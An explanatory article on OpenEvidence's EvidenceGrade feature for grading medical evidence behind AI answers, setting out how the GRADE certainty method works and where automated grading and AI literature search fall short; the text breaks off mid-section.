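# EvidenceGrade: how OpenEvidence grades the medical evidence behind its AI answers

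## OpenEvidence and the July 2026 launch

EvidenceGrade is a feature of OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for doctors, nurses and other clinicians in the United States. It grades the strength of the published research behind an answer from A (strongest) to D (weakest), or U if the system cannot assign a grade. Clinicians who ask a question still get a written answer with references, and now also see the grade and a visual summary of the evidence.

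OpenEvidence says its method builds on GRADE, a system for rating how certain medical evidence is. BMJ Best Practice's *What is GRADE?* reports that more than 100 organizations officially endorse the system. An expert panel usually takes weeks or months to produce a formal GRADE rating. EvidenceGrade produces a letter grade while the clinician waits, so the main question is how closely its grades can match a panel's.

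### How OpenEvidence answers a question

OpenEvidence uses retrieval-augmented generation on curated sources, with explicit citations, according to *OpenEvidence Clinical Question-Answering Platform*, a systematic review of early studies of the tool. In this method, software first searches a collection of documents, and a language model then writes an answer from the results. A general chatbot can answer a medical question from whatever its language model learned in training, which leaves the reader no sure way to trace a sentence back to a paper.

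When a doctor asks, for example, whether a certain blood thinner is safe for a patient with kidney disease, the search finds papers and guidelines that seem relevant. The language model receives the question and text from those documents, then writes an answer that cites them. The doctor can open the references to check the answer.

The search can miss the most important paper, or the model can misreport a paper the search found. References help a careful reader notice when a paper is misreported, but not when one is missing.

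A cited claim that rests on a trial of 10,000 patients looks much the same in fluent prose as a cited claim that rests on a report of six patients. EvidenceGrade is meant to address this further problem. HLTH's *Mount Sinai and OpenEvidence Integrate AI Clinical Decision Support into Epic EHR* (2026) describes the answers as drawing only on peer-reviewed literature and established guidelines, but that restriction doesn't remove the difference in evidence, because journals also peer-review and publish reports on single patients.

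### Trials, observational studies, reviews and guidelines

In a randomized controlled trial, researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. Suppose a computer randomly assigns 2,000 people with high blood pressure to take either a new drug or an old one. The two groups should then be similar in age, habits and general health, and also in things nobody measured. If one group later has clearly fewer strokes, the difference in drugs is the likely reason. Many trials also give the comparison group a placebo, or dummy treatment, and use blinding, which keeps patients and often their doctors from knowing who got which treatment, so that expectations don't affect the results.

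In an observational study, researchers record what happens to patients without assigning their treatment. If doctors tend to give a new drug to their fitter patients, those patients will have fewer strokes even if the drug does nothing. Statistical adjustment can correct only for differences that researchers measured. Still, observational studies can follow very large numbers of people for decades, which makes them useful for studying rare harms. They are also the natural choice for learning how a disease unfolds, because nobody can randomize people to have it.

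A systematic review uses a stated search method to gather all the studies on a question, then appraises each one. If the studies are similar enough, the reviewers may pool their results in a meta-analysis. The stated search method guards against picking convenient papers, which is the weakness of a narrative review, where an expert summarizes the literature without a fixed method for choosing it. But a systematic review doesn't correct the flaws in the trials it includes.

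A guideline contains a professional body's recommendations for clinicians, and its writers weigh harms, costs and patients' preferences as well as the research. A panel can therefore strongly recommend a treatment on weak evidence, for instance when the treatment is harmless and the disease is deadly. Under GRADE, panels rate the certainty of the evidence separately from the strength of the recommendation.

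### What the company announced

The trade publication Fierce Healthcare was the first to report on the feature, in *OpenEvidence launches medical AI copilot feature that grades medical evidence* on July 9, 2026. The article included screenshots and an explanation from Daniel Nadler, the company's founder and chief executive. Nadler named the physician-scientists Samuel Finlayson and Travis Zack and the machine learning scientists Evan Hernandez and Eric Lehman as leaders of the work. He said the team had consulted experts in evidence synthesis and adapted the approaches of Cochrane, a non-profit network that produces systematic reviews, to real-time use.

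The company's own release followed on July 10. In it, OpenEvidence (2026) said that AI systems summarizing several sources are well known to "gloss over differences in the quality of those sources." As an example, the company compared a randomized, blinded, placebo-controlled trial with a small observational study in a foreign population. It argued that a physician might reasonably base a life-or-death decision on the trial but not on the small study.

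In the release, OpenEvidence makes a large claim and a modest one about EvidenceGrade. The large claim is that EvidenceGrade solves this problem and grades evidence by how safely physicians can apply it in practice. That is more than a rating of evidence can do. Good trials may prove that a drug prevents strokes, but the drug may still be dangerous for a patient with a bleeding ulcer.

Finlayson, the company's senior vice president of medical AI, said that expert appraisal teams do invaluable work but cannot cover every question that comes up in everyday practice, and that the company built EvidenceGrade to extend their methods to as many questions as possible. He called the feature "a complement to traditional evidence synthesis" and a starting point that would improve as clinicians helped refine it. In its blog post on the method, the company calls it a "first attempt", according to *EvidenceGrade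 vs GRADE*, an article by iatroX, a competing search tool that centers on UK guidance. The article also describes the company as reasonably careful in how it relates the feature to formal GRADE.

OpenEvidence points out that formal graded reviews exist for only a fraction of the questions clinicians face. For the rest, a doctor in a hurry has had little beyond their own reading of the references, so there is a fairly strong case that a rough grade is better than none. But errors in the grade are also hardest to spot on those questions, because no expert panel has produced a rating to compare it with. The release reports no test of how often the letter grades agree with experts' ratings.

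### Users, money and content

OpenEvidence, which is based in Miami, had 860,000 clinician users in May 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenEvidence Brings Hands-Free Medical AI to 860,000 Clinicians*. By July, Fierce Healthcare put the number at 915,000 clinicians with verified US licenses, including more than 690,000 physicians.

Daily use is less clear. The company has reported that over 40% of US physicians, or about 400,000, consult OpenEvidence daily. In its July release, it says a majority do. The earlier figures imply a profession of about a million, so a majority would mean that more than 500,000 of the 690,000 verified physicians use the tool every day. That would be a remarkable rate, and these are the company's own figures. Either way, a letter grade shown in OpenEvidence reaches a large share of US doctors.

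OpenEvidence is free for clinicians, and Zack told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the company was dedicated to making everything free, supported by advertising. Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU* reports a $250 million funding round and a $12 billion valuation, and says that drug companies are moving advertising money to OpenEvidence from older services for doctors. The company has a potential conflict of interest because it grades the evidence for some treatments whose makers buy its advertising. This is a good reason to make the grading rules public, though it isn't evidence that advertisers influence the letter grades.

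OpenEvidence's *Network Terms of Use* (May 2025 version) states that the service is for educational and informational purposes only and does not replace a professional's clinical judgment. Clinicians are "solely responsible for evaluating the information" they obtain. EvidenceGrade, which came a year later, offers help with that evaluation. The terms also allow the company to sell non-personal data, including data from users' questions.

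The tool's sources depend partly on what publishers let it use. OpenEvidence has content agreements with two leading medical journals, *JAMA* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*. It added a subscription agreement with Springer Nature that took effect on August 5, 2026, less than a month after EvidenceGrade's launch. *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026) says the deal will let physicians retrieve and cite the publisher's peer-reviewed content during patient care. As the collection grows, the same question may bring up different papers, so the answer's letter grade could change even without new research.

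Two partnerships relate more directly to grading. OpenEvidence shows systematic reviews in its answers through a partnership with Cochrane. Its partnership with the American Academy of Otolaryngology–Head and Neck Surgery Foundation, the foundation of the ear, nose and throat surgeons' society, aims to keep practice guidelines in line with the latest evidence. The company says it will keep showing this formally appraised material wherever it exists and use EvidenceGrade to provide structured grading for questions the material doesn't cover.

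### Into the patient record

During 2026, OpenEvidence moved from a website that doctors visited on their own to a tool inside hospitals' electronic health records. Sutter Health, a Californian hospital group, announced in February that its physicians would be able to search it from within their record system. The University of Texas Medical Branch went live in March, and its clinicians log in with their hospital credentials and ask questions in natural language (UTMB, 2026). Mount Sinai in New York followed on March 31, with a rollout that also covers nurses and pharmacists. "Clinicians, particularly our doctors, were asking for it," Mount Sinai's chief clinical innovation officer, Nicholas Gavin, said in Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence launches hands-free voice AI feature, expands hospital footprint with Cedars-Sinai tie-up*.

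Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles followed in May with a closer link, in which the tool connects the literature to the patient's own procedures, medications, allergies and other illnesses, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Cedars-Sinai gives clinicians enterprise access to OpenEvidence*. Cedars-Sinai says a committee of data scientists, clinicians and administrators reviews every AI system before it goes live and audits its effects afterwards. NewYork-Presbyterian, which has 10 hospitals, announced its deployment on the day of the first look at EvidenceGrade.

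As of July, these hospital systems were using the version with advertising, though Nadler said the company was developing one without it for large systems that wanted the option. On December 3, 2026, the company began letting any US hospital or practice connect OpenEvidence to its record system for free, as Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*. The offer covers any certified record system, with no license or integration fees, and the company already has partnerships with more than 500 health systems and provider groups, according to Pennic (2026) in *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System and Practice*. Six months after the Cedars-Sinai launch, over 60% of queries there drew on the patient's record.

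This affects grading because a question that includes the patient's record is narrower than most questions researchers have studied. A trial may show that a drug works in adults with heart failure, but that result is weaker evidence for an 84-year-old who also has failing kidneys and nine other prescriptions, and whom the trial would probably have excluded. In GRADE, this mismatch is called indirectness and is a reason to lower a rating.

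### Outside the United States

Clinicians in the UK and EU cannot use the tool. On April 28, 2026, the health technology site HIStalk reported that OpenEvidence had withdrawn from both, according to Telecare Aware. The company's notice, reproduced in a Spanish-language article headed *OpenEvidence*, does not date the block but attributes it to "mounting regulatory uncertainty" over the treatment of AI systems, including under the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. The exclusion was still in the company's terms on November 4, when iatroX checked them for *OpenEvidence outside the US* (2026).

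In September, OpenEvidence announced a project with the AI company Anthropic to bring its tool to physicians in low- and middle-income countries in Africa and Asia, and a separate initiative with Penn Medicine (Landi, 2026, *OpenEvidence partners with Anthropic, Penn Medicine to expand physician access to AI*). The launch release gives a study in a "foreign population" as an example of weaker support for an American doctor's decision. For a doctor in Nairobi, a trial that enrolled only patients in Boston is the foreign one, so the same paper may deserve a different weight there than in the United States.

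## How GRADE rates a body of evidence

GRADE stands for Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation. It dates from 2000, when people unhappy with the many grading systems in health care formed the GRADE Working Group. Raters use it to grade a body of evidence rather than individual papers. A body of evidence is all the studies that bear on one question and one outcome, and raters express their certainty in it on a four-level scale.

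The table shows what each level means, following BMJ Best Practice, and the wording that *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends for reporting a finding at that level. Core GRADE is a simplified version of GRADE, which its developers set out in seven articles in *The BMJ*.

| Certainty | What it means | How to word a finding |
|---|---|---|
| High | The true effect is very likely similar to the estimate | The drug reduces strokes |
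| Moderate | The true effect is probably close to the estimate | The drug likely reduces strokes |
| Low | The true effect might be markedly different | The drug may reduce strokes |
| Very low | The true effect is probably markedly different | We are very uncertain whether the drug reduces strokes |

### From a question to an estimate

Raters begin with a question that specifies a population, an intervention, a comparison and an outcome (PICO). For example, they could grade the evidence on whether blood thinners, compared with no treatment, reduce strokes in adults over 75 with an irregular heartbeat, but "Do blood thinners work?" is too vague to grade. Raters use all four parts of the question to decide which studies count.

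They also choose the outcomes in advance and classify each as critical, important or unimportant. *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence* (Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of Cochrane's handbook for reviewers, allows up to seven outcomes per table, which should include harms. An outcome that matters to patients stays in the table even if no study measured it.

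GRADE rates the evidence for each outcome separately, because the same studies can provide stronger evidence for one outcome than for another. The handbook's example is a review of nine trials of compression stockings on long flights. The evidence that stockings prevent symptomless clots in the deep veins is of high certainty. The evidence on clots in the surface veins is of moderate certainty, and the evidence on swelling is of low certainty, partly because the people measuring the swelling knew who had worn the stockings.

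The next step is to search for evidence, ideally as part of a systematic review. A narrow search can miss many relevant studies. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for trials of one class of allergy drug in chronic hives, in which 24 of the 34 relevant trials were in Chinese.

Where possible, a meta-analysis gives a single estimate of the effect. For events such as strokes, this is often a risk ratio, which is the risk with the treatment divided by the risk without it. A risk ratio of 0.75 means a quarter fewer events, but the benefit to a patient depends on the baseline risk, the risk without treatment. As Schünemann and colleagues illustrate, the same ratio lowers a risk of 80% to 60%, but a risk of 20% to only 15%. Raters therefore convert the ratio into events per 1,000 patients. They do the same with both ends of the 95% confidence interval, the range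 in which the true effect plausibly lies.

### The starting level

GRADE starts evidence from randomized trials at high certainty and evidence from observational studies at low, because patient groups in observational studies can differ in ways that were not measured.

Raters who assess observational studies with ROBINS-I (Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies of Interventions) may start at high instead of low. The tool already covers the bias that comes from the lack of randomization, so starting at low as well would count the same flaw twice. Raters should still generally take off two levels for that bias, which brings the rating back to low. Schünemann and colleagues say there are very few examples where a smaller reduction is appropriate.

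Studies with no comparison group nearly always provide very low-certainty evidence. *Core GRADE 4* makes an exception for harms that only treated people can suffer. One study followed more than 97,000 people after an outpatient colonoscopy and found 0.85 bowel perforations per 1,000. Bowels hardly ever perforate on their own in a given month, so a comparison group would have added almost nothing, and the evidence on this harm can have high certainty.

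### Five grounds for rating down

Raters then look for problems. Each of the five grounds can lower the rating by one level, or by two if the problem is very serious, but the rating can't fall below very low.

Risk of bias is the chance that a study's design or conduct has distorted its result. In trials, bias usually comes from staff being able to foresee which treatment the next patient will get, a lack of blinding, heavy loss of patients to follow-up, or selective reporting of results. Blinding matters much more for pain scores than for death counts.

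One poor trial does not necessarily lower the rating of a body of evidence. *Core GRADE 4* suggests rating down when studies at high risk of bias dominate the pooled estimate, with 55% or 65% of the statistical weight as possible cut-offs. If studies at low risk of bias carry substantial weight and give clearly different results, raters should rely on those studies alone and leave the rating unchanged. In a review of corticosteroids for pneumonia, the trials at low risk of bias found that the drugs shortened hospital stays by 1 day, while the weaker trials found 4.4 days, so the reviewers used the one-day figure.

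Inconsistency means that results differ widely between studies without a good explanation. Raters compare the estimates, check how far the confidence intervals overlap and use statistical tests of variation. Sometimes differences between patients explain the results. For example, surgery to clear a neck artery helps patients with symptoms and a severe narrowing but appears to harm those with a slight narrowing and no symptoms, so raters should make a separate table for each group instead of lowering the rating for a meaningless average. Because it's easy to find an explanation after the fact, *Core GRADE 3* (2025) advises raters to check whether the researchers tested only a few hypotheses, stated beforehand, and whether they compared the groups within trials or between them.

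Indirectness is a mismatch between the question and the studies, and it can arise in any of the four PICO parts. In *Core GRADE 5*, Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues (2025) are most concerned about surrogate outcomes, such as bone density when patients care about fractures. Indirectness also arises when a trial compares the new treatment with something worse than normal care.

A difference in age is typically not enough to lower the rating. Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues argue that the relative effect of a treatment seldom changes with age or other illnesses, so raters should lower the rating only if they have a reason to expect a different effect. Failing kidneys may well be such a reason, but the rater has to state it.

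Imprecision is uncertainty that comes from too few patients or events, and it shows up as a wide confidence interval. Raters judge the interval against a threshold they choose, which can be no effect or the minimal important difference, the smallest change that patients would consider important. They lower the certainty rating by one level if the interval crosses the threshold, and usually by two if it includes both an important benefit and an important harm.

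Rating imprecision is therefore partly a value judgment. *Core GRADE 2* gives the example of another analysis of corticosteroids for pneumonia, in which the drugs prevented 29 deaths per 1,000 patients, with an interval from 6 to 52. Raters will rate this evidence down if they regard 10 deaths per 1,000 as the smallest important difference, but not if they choose 5.

A confidence interval that doesn't cross the threshold can still mislead when the trials are small and the effect looks implausibly large, because later trials often fail to repeat such effects. For relative reductions of more than about 30% or 40%, raters compare the total number of patients with the number that one properly planned trial would need, and rate down the evidence if the total is smaller.

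Publication bias arises when studies stay unpublished because of their results. *Core GRADE 4* cites an investigation of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency judged 38 positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the 36 with negative or questionable results, 22 were never published and 11 were published as if they were positive. The published literature therefore contained 48 apparently positive trials and only three others.

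Raters can seldom compare journal articles with a regulator's files, so judging publication bias involves guesswork. The classic warning sign is a set of small trials, all or most of them run by the manufacturer. Another is a lopsided scatter of results in which small trials with disappointing findings seem to be missing. Core GRADE users record publication bias as either "undetected" or "strongly suspected", and rate down only in the second case.

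### Three grounds for rating up

Observational evidence can also rise from its low start, though this is unusual and only well-conducted studies qualify.

Raters can also raise a rating when the effect is large. They may add one level if a treatment at least halves or doubles a risk, and two if it changes the risk more than fivefold, because hidden differences between groups can easily produce a small effect but rarely one this large. Studies of bicycle helmets found that the odds of a head injury were about 70% lower among cyclists who wore them. Schünemann and colleagues consider that effect large enough to raise the rating to moderate.

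Raters may also raise the rating a level for a dose-response gradient, meaning that larger doses go with larger effects. Low doses of the painkiller rofecoxib were associated with a 33% higher risk of heart and circulatory events, and higher doses with more than double the risk. A gradient can be misleading, though. Several studies found that people who drank more coffee had more pancreatic cancer, but *Core GRADE 4* explains that the real cause was smoking, because heavier smokers also drank more coffee.

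The remaining ground applies when every plausible bias would have worked against the finding. A review covering 38 million patients found higher death rates in private for-profit hospitals than in not-for-profit ones. The not-for-profit hospitals probably had sicker patients, which should have made their results worse, so the true gap may be larger. Core GRADE omits this ground and keeps the other two.

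After rating each outcome, raters can rate the evidence as a whole, usually by taking the lowest rating among the critical outcomes. If a treatment has high-certainty evidence of benefit but low-certainty evidence on a critical harm, the overall rating is low.

### A worked example

Suppose a doctor asks whether a hypothetical heart drug is better than a placebo at keeping people over 80 with stable heart failure out of hospital over the next year. A systematic review finds three randomized trials with a total of 600 patients, aged 45 to 65, who had recently been in hospital. Within a year, 63 of the 300 patients who took the drug went back into hospital, compared with 79 of the 300 who took the placebo. The pooled risk ratio is 0.80, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 1.07.

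The doctor's patients are at lower risk than people who have just left hospital. A registry shows that about 100 in 1,000 of them go into hospital in a year, so the raters apply the trial results to that baseline:

- Best estimate: 100 × 0.80 = 80, or 20 fewer patients in hospital per 1,000
- Favorable end of the interval: 100 × 0.60 = 60, or 40 fewer
- Unfavorable end: 100 × 1.07 = 107, or 7 more

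Because these are randomized trials, the rating starts at high. If all three were blinded, lost few patients and had similar results, and if a public funder paid for them and nothing suggests that other trials are missing, the raters have no reason to mark the evidence down for risk of bias, inconsistency or publication bias.

To judge imprecision, the raters need a threshold, and they decide that patients would care about a difference of 10 per 1,000. The best estimate is 20 fewer patients in hospital per 1,000, which exceeds the threshold, so they rate their certainty that the drug has an important benefit. Because the interval also includes benefits smaller than 10 and no benefit at all, they lower the certainty by one level, to moderate. They don't lower it by two because the worst plausible result, 7 more patients in hospital, is too small to be an important harm. If they had set the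 threshold at 5, the interval would have included an important harm, and they would probably have lowered the certainty by two levels.

The raters consider indirectness last. The trial patients were decades younger, which wouldn't normally matter. But suppose this drug works through the kidneys, whose function declines with age. The raters then have a specific reason to expect a weaker effect in people over 80, so they lower the rating by another level. They don't lower it further for the difference in baseline risk, because they have already allowed for that in the arithmetic.

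The evidence ends up rated low certainty, so the raters write that the drug may reduce hospital admissions in people over 80 with stable heart failure. The overall rating would still be low if they had also judged dangerously low blood pressure a critical outcome and rated the evidence for it moderate.

The chapter by Schünemann and colleagues gives a very similar example from a real review, on probiotics for children taking antibiotics. In children over 5, four trials with 624 participants gave a risk ratio for diarrhea of 0.81, with an interval from 0.53 to 1.21. This means 22 fewer cases per 1,000 children, with a range from 53 fewer to 24 more. The reviewers also rated this evidence low, but their reasons were imprecision and the risk of bias from losing many children to follow-up.

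### Certainty and strength of recommendation

After rating the evidence, a guideline panel decides whether to recommend for or against a treatment, and whether to make that recommendation strong or conditional (also called weak). A strong recommendation implies that all or almost all informed people would make the same choice. A conditional one implies that their choices would vary, so the doctor and patient need to discuss the decision.

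Certainty of evidence is only one influence on how strongly a panel recommends a treatment. *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt and colleagues, 2025) also lists the balance of benefits, harms and burdens, and patients' values and preferences. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and fairness are secondary, and matter most when a panel advises on a whole population. For example, high-certainty evidence might show that a drug prevents one stroke per 1,000 patients but makes half of them nauseous. A strong recommendation for that drug would be hard to defend.

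The reverse case, a strong recommendation based on low-certainty evidence, is rarer. Panels should generally make strong recommendations only when the certainty of the evidence is high or moderate. MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence*, a help page for guideline writers, describes five kinds of situation that may justify an exception. In each, the panel would feel little regret if later research proved it wrong. One is a life-threatening illness in which the treatment might prevent death.

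Sepsis, in which an infection causes organs to fail, fits that description. ESICM's *The 2026 Surviving Sepsis Campaign Guidelines have just been released* (2026) announces new guidelines for adults and children from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign, a joint project of European and American intensive care societies. For children with suspected septic shock, the panel recommends starting antimicrobial drugs as soon as possible, ideally within an hour. InpharmD's *Provide a key summary of new updates of the Surviving Sepsis Guidelines* lists this as a strong recommendation based on very low certainty evidence. Better evidence may never become available, because a trial that delayed antibiotics for children in shock would be hard to justify.

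In the same guideline, the panel suggests keeping the oxygen level in a large central vein at 70% or above in children with septic shock, when doctors have access to that vein. The certainty is again very low, but this recommendation is only conditional. A clinician who saw only the certainty ratings would not know that the two recommendations differ in strength.

Weak evidence can also support strong advice against a treatment. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variant spread, and laboratory tests showed that the antibodies neutralized it poorly. According to *Core GRADE 5*, the WHO panel concluded that the original trials were now very indirect evidence and strongly recommended against the drugs, even though no trial had tested them in patients with omicron.

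### When raters may say they used GRADE

The GRADE Working Group publishes minimum criteria, last updated in May 2023, for saying that a rating used GRADE. Four apply to any rating of evidence:

- Certainty has to mean what the group means by it: confidence that the true effect lies on one side of a threshold or within a particular range.
- Raters must explicitly consider all eight grounds, the five for rating down and the three for rating up, though they may use other names for them.
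- They must rate each critical or important outcome, harms included, on the GRADE scale.
- They should present the results in GRADE evidence tables based on systematic reviews. At the very least, they must clearly describe the evidence and how they found and appraised it.

Three more requirements apply to panels that make recommendations. Panels must judge explicit criteria and give the evidence behind each judgment. They must describe the size and balance of the benefits and harms and how much each outcome matters. They must also use the two directions and two strengths for their recommendations.

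The GRADE Working Group discourages "modified GRADE" approaches because many variants would bring back the confusion it formed to reduce. Core GRADE does not quite fit the requirement to consider all eight factors, since it has only two grounds for rating up. OpenEvidence says that EvidenceGrade builds on GRADE, which is a weaker claim than saying that it uses GRADE. The group's criteria for using GRADE apply only to the stronger claim.

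### Hours of work and human disagreement

Doing all this properly takes a long time. GRADE Working Group's *The Time Cost of Rigorous Methods* (2026) discusses a team led by Crocker that timed its use of RoB 2, Cochrane's tool for judging risk of bias in randomized trials. The team was reviewing 129 studies of community programs that help older people stay independent. The tool took an average of 358 minutes per study, or almost six hours.

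Much of that time went on repetition, because raters judge the randomization once per study but judge the tool's other four areas, such as missing data, separately for every result. The studies averaged 7.6 relevant results each, or about 47 minutes per result. In the team's model, each study took a base of about 272 minutes, plus 22 for each additional result and 14 for each additional report. Practice helped only a little, and reviewers who had already assessed 25 or more studies still needed over five hours for each.

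These figures come from one team and a review of unusually complicated programs, so a simple drug trial may take less time to assess. But counting only the fixed time, the three trials in the worked example would take more than 13 hours, and that covers just one of the five grounds for rating down. This workload helps explain why researchers want to automate the process.

Even after hours of work, raters don't always agree. BMJ Best Practice acknowledges that GRADE can't be applied mechanically and that two people may reasonably rate the same evidence differently. Researchers usually measure agreement with a statistic called kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On the scale in *A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate agreement and 0.61 to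 0.80 as substantial.

*Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, a recent review of existing reviews, reports how closely its raters agreed on GRADE ratings. One reviewer rated the evidence alongside three colleagues in turn. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from moderate to perfect depending on the colleague, with values of 0.5, 0.75 and 1.00 and an average of 0.75. The same pairs agreed more closely, at 0.92 on average, when they used a checklist to rate the quality of the reviews themselves.

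Training greatly improves agreement between raters, at least for risk of bias. *Effect of standardized training on the reliability* compared pairs of inexperienced raters who used an earlier Cochrane tool. With minimal training, kappa ranged from 0.00 to 0.38, depending on the item, while pairs with standardized training scored between 0.93 and 1.00. High agreement shows that the raters had learned to apply the same rules, but it doesn't guarantee that their ratings were correct. RoB 2, the newer tool, has proved harder to use consistently, and *Core GRADE 4* notes several reports of low agreement between its raters.

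In *From the Trenches* (2012), Hartling, Fernandes and colleagues had two reviewers independently grade the evidence in three systematic reviews. They noted that much had been written about GRADE but few studies had systematically evaluated it. Any comparison between a machine's grade and an expert's has to allow for the possibility that a second expert might have rated the evidence differently.

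## Which questions are graded, and which papers are found

Nadler told Fierce Healthcare that EvidenceGrade first classifies each question as suitable for grading or not, then scores the papers that the search has retrieved. Good scoring can't make up for a lack of evidence to rate, or for a search that missed the best trial.

### Questions that suit a grade

A certainty rating applies to an estimate, so a question can be graded only if studies can answer it with an estimate. Examples include "Does this drug prevent strokes?", "How often does it cause bleeding?", "How many clots does this scan miss?" and "How many people with this cancer are alive after five years?" The best study design differs between these questions, but better research could change the answer to any of them.

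Clinicians also use OpenEvidence for other work. *OpenEvidence*, a review by Julia Martyniuk and Cara McNeil in a librarians' journal, lists patient handouts, paperwork and more than 50 clinical calculators among the tool's features. *Promise or Precaution* (Benjamin, Masters and colleagues, 2026) also mentions letters to insurers requesting advance approval of a treatment.

Most of these requests have nothing to rate. A doctor who asks what nephrotic syndrome is wants a definition, which no trial could show to be wrong. A calcium calculation is either correct or incorrect. A patient handout isn't an estimate of anything, though it may be clear or confusing.

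Some requests are harder to classify. An antibiotic's label gives the usual dose, but it takes trials to find out whether a higher dose cures more people. A stroke-risk calculator does simple arithmetic, but researchers can test how well its scores predict strokes. A letter to an insurer may argue that one drug works better than a cheaper one, which is a claim that evidence can support or contradict.

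OpenEvidence already rejects some requests as outside its scope, as Martyniuk and McNeil found when they asked for a poem about medicine. The suitability check has to exclude more questions than that, because a request for a definition is within scope but still shouldn't get a grade.

This makes it hard to take literally the company's statement that it grades the evidence behind "every answer". Perhaps unsuitable questions get a U instead of a letter from A to D. But a U could then mean either that the question needs no evidence or that the search found none worth grading. Only the second would be a warning to a doctor about to prescribe a drug. In his account, Nadler doesn't say which cases the U covers, how the system decides that a question is suitable, or how often it gets this wrong.

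If the system rejects a treatment question by mistake, the doctor gets no grade but still has the references. The system can also accept a question it should have rejected, and the doctor then sees a meaningless letter grade.

### One letter for several claims

The company's descriptions don't quite agree on what a letter grade applies to. According to the launch release, EvidenceGrade grades the evidence behind an answer. In a second release, on July 20, OpenEvidence (2026) says the grading happens "on every answer" and covers the evidence used to inform it. But the caption to a company diagram in Fierce Healthcare describes a process that runs "from a gradeable claim to a final letter grade."

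Both could be true if the system picks out an answer's main claim, grades the evidence for it and shows that grade for the whole answer. This is a guess, but both releases present the letter as the answer's grade, so clinicians will probably read it that way.

The difference matters because one answer often contains several kinds of claim. Suppose a doctor asks how to confirm and treat a suspected attack of gout in a man with a transplanted kidney. The table shows three claims the answer might include, with invented evidence for each.

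| Claim in the answer | Kind of claim | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|---|
| A hypothetical drug eases the pain within a day | Treatment | Three randomized trials with 900 patients |
| An ultrasound scan of the joint can confirm gout | Diagnosis | Two studies that compared the scan with a joint fluid test in 150 patients |
| The drug can damage muscles in people who take a common anti-rejection medicine | Safety | Four reports of single patients |

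No single letter describes all three well. A high grade based on the trials would be accurate for pain relief, but a hurried reader might think that the safety claim was equally well supported, or that the trials had shown the drug to be safe for this patient. They did not show this if they excluded people with transplants. A low grade based on the four reports would make a well-tested painkiller look doubtful. A middling grade would be inaccurate for both claims.

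The four reports can't establish how common the muscle damage is, but they may be reason enough to choose a different drug for this man.

Formal raters mostly avoid this problem because they grade each outcome separately. A GRADE panel would treat the scan and the drug as separate questions, with one rating for pain relief and another for muscle damage. Even if the panel added an overall one, readers could still see the individual ratings in the table.

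OpenEvidence could similarly give each claim its own letter, but the software would have to split prose into claims without losing their conditions. "Give the drug unless the patient takes an anti-rejection medicine" becomes dangerous if the software cuts it off after "drug". Several letters per answer would also take longer to read, and part of EvidenceGrade's appeal is that a doctor can read it at a glance.

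According to iatroX, a competitor, OpenEvidence acknowledges in its blog post on the method that answers often mix diagnosis, treatment, prognosis and safety, and that automated retrieval may miss studies. Independent research on AI search tools supports the point about missed studies.

### What a fast search can miss

Systematic reviewers search slowly because they are trying to find every relevant study. Lau and Golder (2025), in *Comparison of Elicit AI and Traditional Literature Searching in Evidence Syntheses*, describe the search for a Cochrane review of drugs that widen blood vessels in women having fertility treatment. The reviewers searched several general medical databases, a Latin American one, a collection of unpublished and informally published reports, clinical trial registries and the reference lists of relevant articles. For another Cochrane review, on breast reconstruction,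 reviewers screened 6,308 records to find 41 qualifying publications.

OpenEvidence reliably cites papers that exist. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) checked all 4,979 citations OpenEvidence gave for 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. In *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* (Ettien, Downing and colleagues, 2026), librarians tested six AI tools in August and September 2024. OpenEvidence was the only one that invented no citations, and the librarians judged all of its papers relevant.

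OpenEvidence's lists were short, though. When six librarians made a first request about a method of explaining care to patients before they leave hospital, it gave them 15 citations in total, including repeats. A simple search of PubMed, the free US database of medical literature, returned 36 papers. OpenEvidence has changed a great deal since 2024, so the exact numbers matter less than the fact that a tool can cite real papers and still miss important ones.

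Researchers have measured how many studies other AI tools miss. In early 2025, Lau and Golder gave the questions from four published reviews to Elicit, an AI research assistant. Elicit found 39.5% of the eligible studies on average, while the original searches found 94.5%. *Evaluation of AI Tools Versus the PRISMA Method for Literature Search* also tested Elicit on four reviews about glaucoma, an eye disease. Elicit found 15 of 30 studies for one review, but only 2 of 32 for another.

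*Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* tested ChatGPT's deep research mode on dental implants. ChatGPT found 11 of the 23 relevant articles, which is about as well as Elicit did in its better results. It took 19 minutes, while the two human reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

None of these tests involved OpenEvidence, and newer systems may search better. But the reason Elicit missed studies is relevant to any tool that keeps only the top-ranked papers. Its search missed 91 of the studies included in the four original reviews. Of those, 76 were in the database it searched, but Elicit didn't rank them among the 500 most relevant, so licensing more journals would not fix that problem.

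AI search can also find studies that people miss. Elicit found 11 eligible studies that the original reviewers had overlooked, including four randomized trials of fertility treatment that were missing from the two largest databases the reviewers used.

OpenEvidence doesn't always need an exhaustive search to answer a doctor's question. If it finds a recent, careful systematic review, the reviewers have already done the slow searching, and it hardly matters whether the tool also finds each trial they included. Missed papers matter most when no such review exists, and the company says those are also the questions where EvidenceGrade is most needed.

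### Papers that are easier to find

Some kinds of study are easier to find than others, so the papers a search misses can tilt the evidence toward one side. Missing papers at random would do less harm, because it would make the evidence look thinner than it is without favoring either side.

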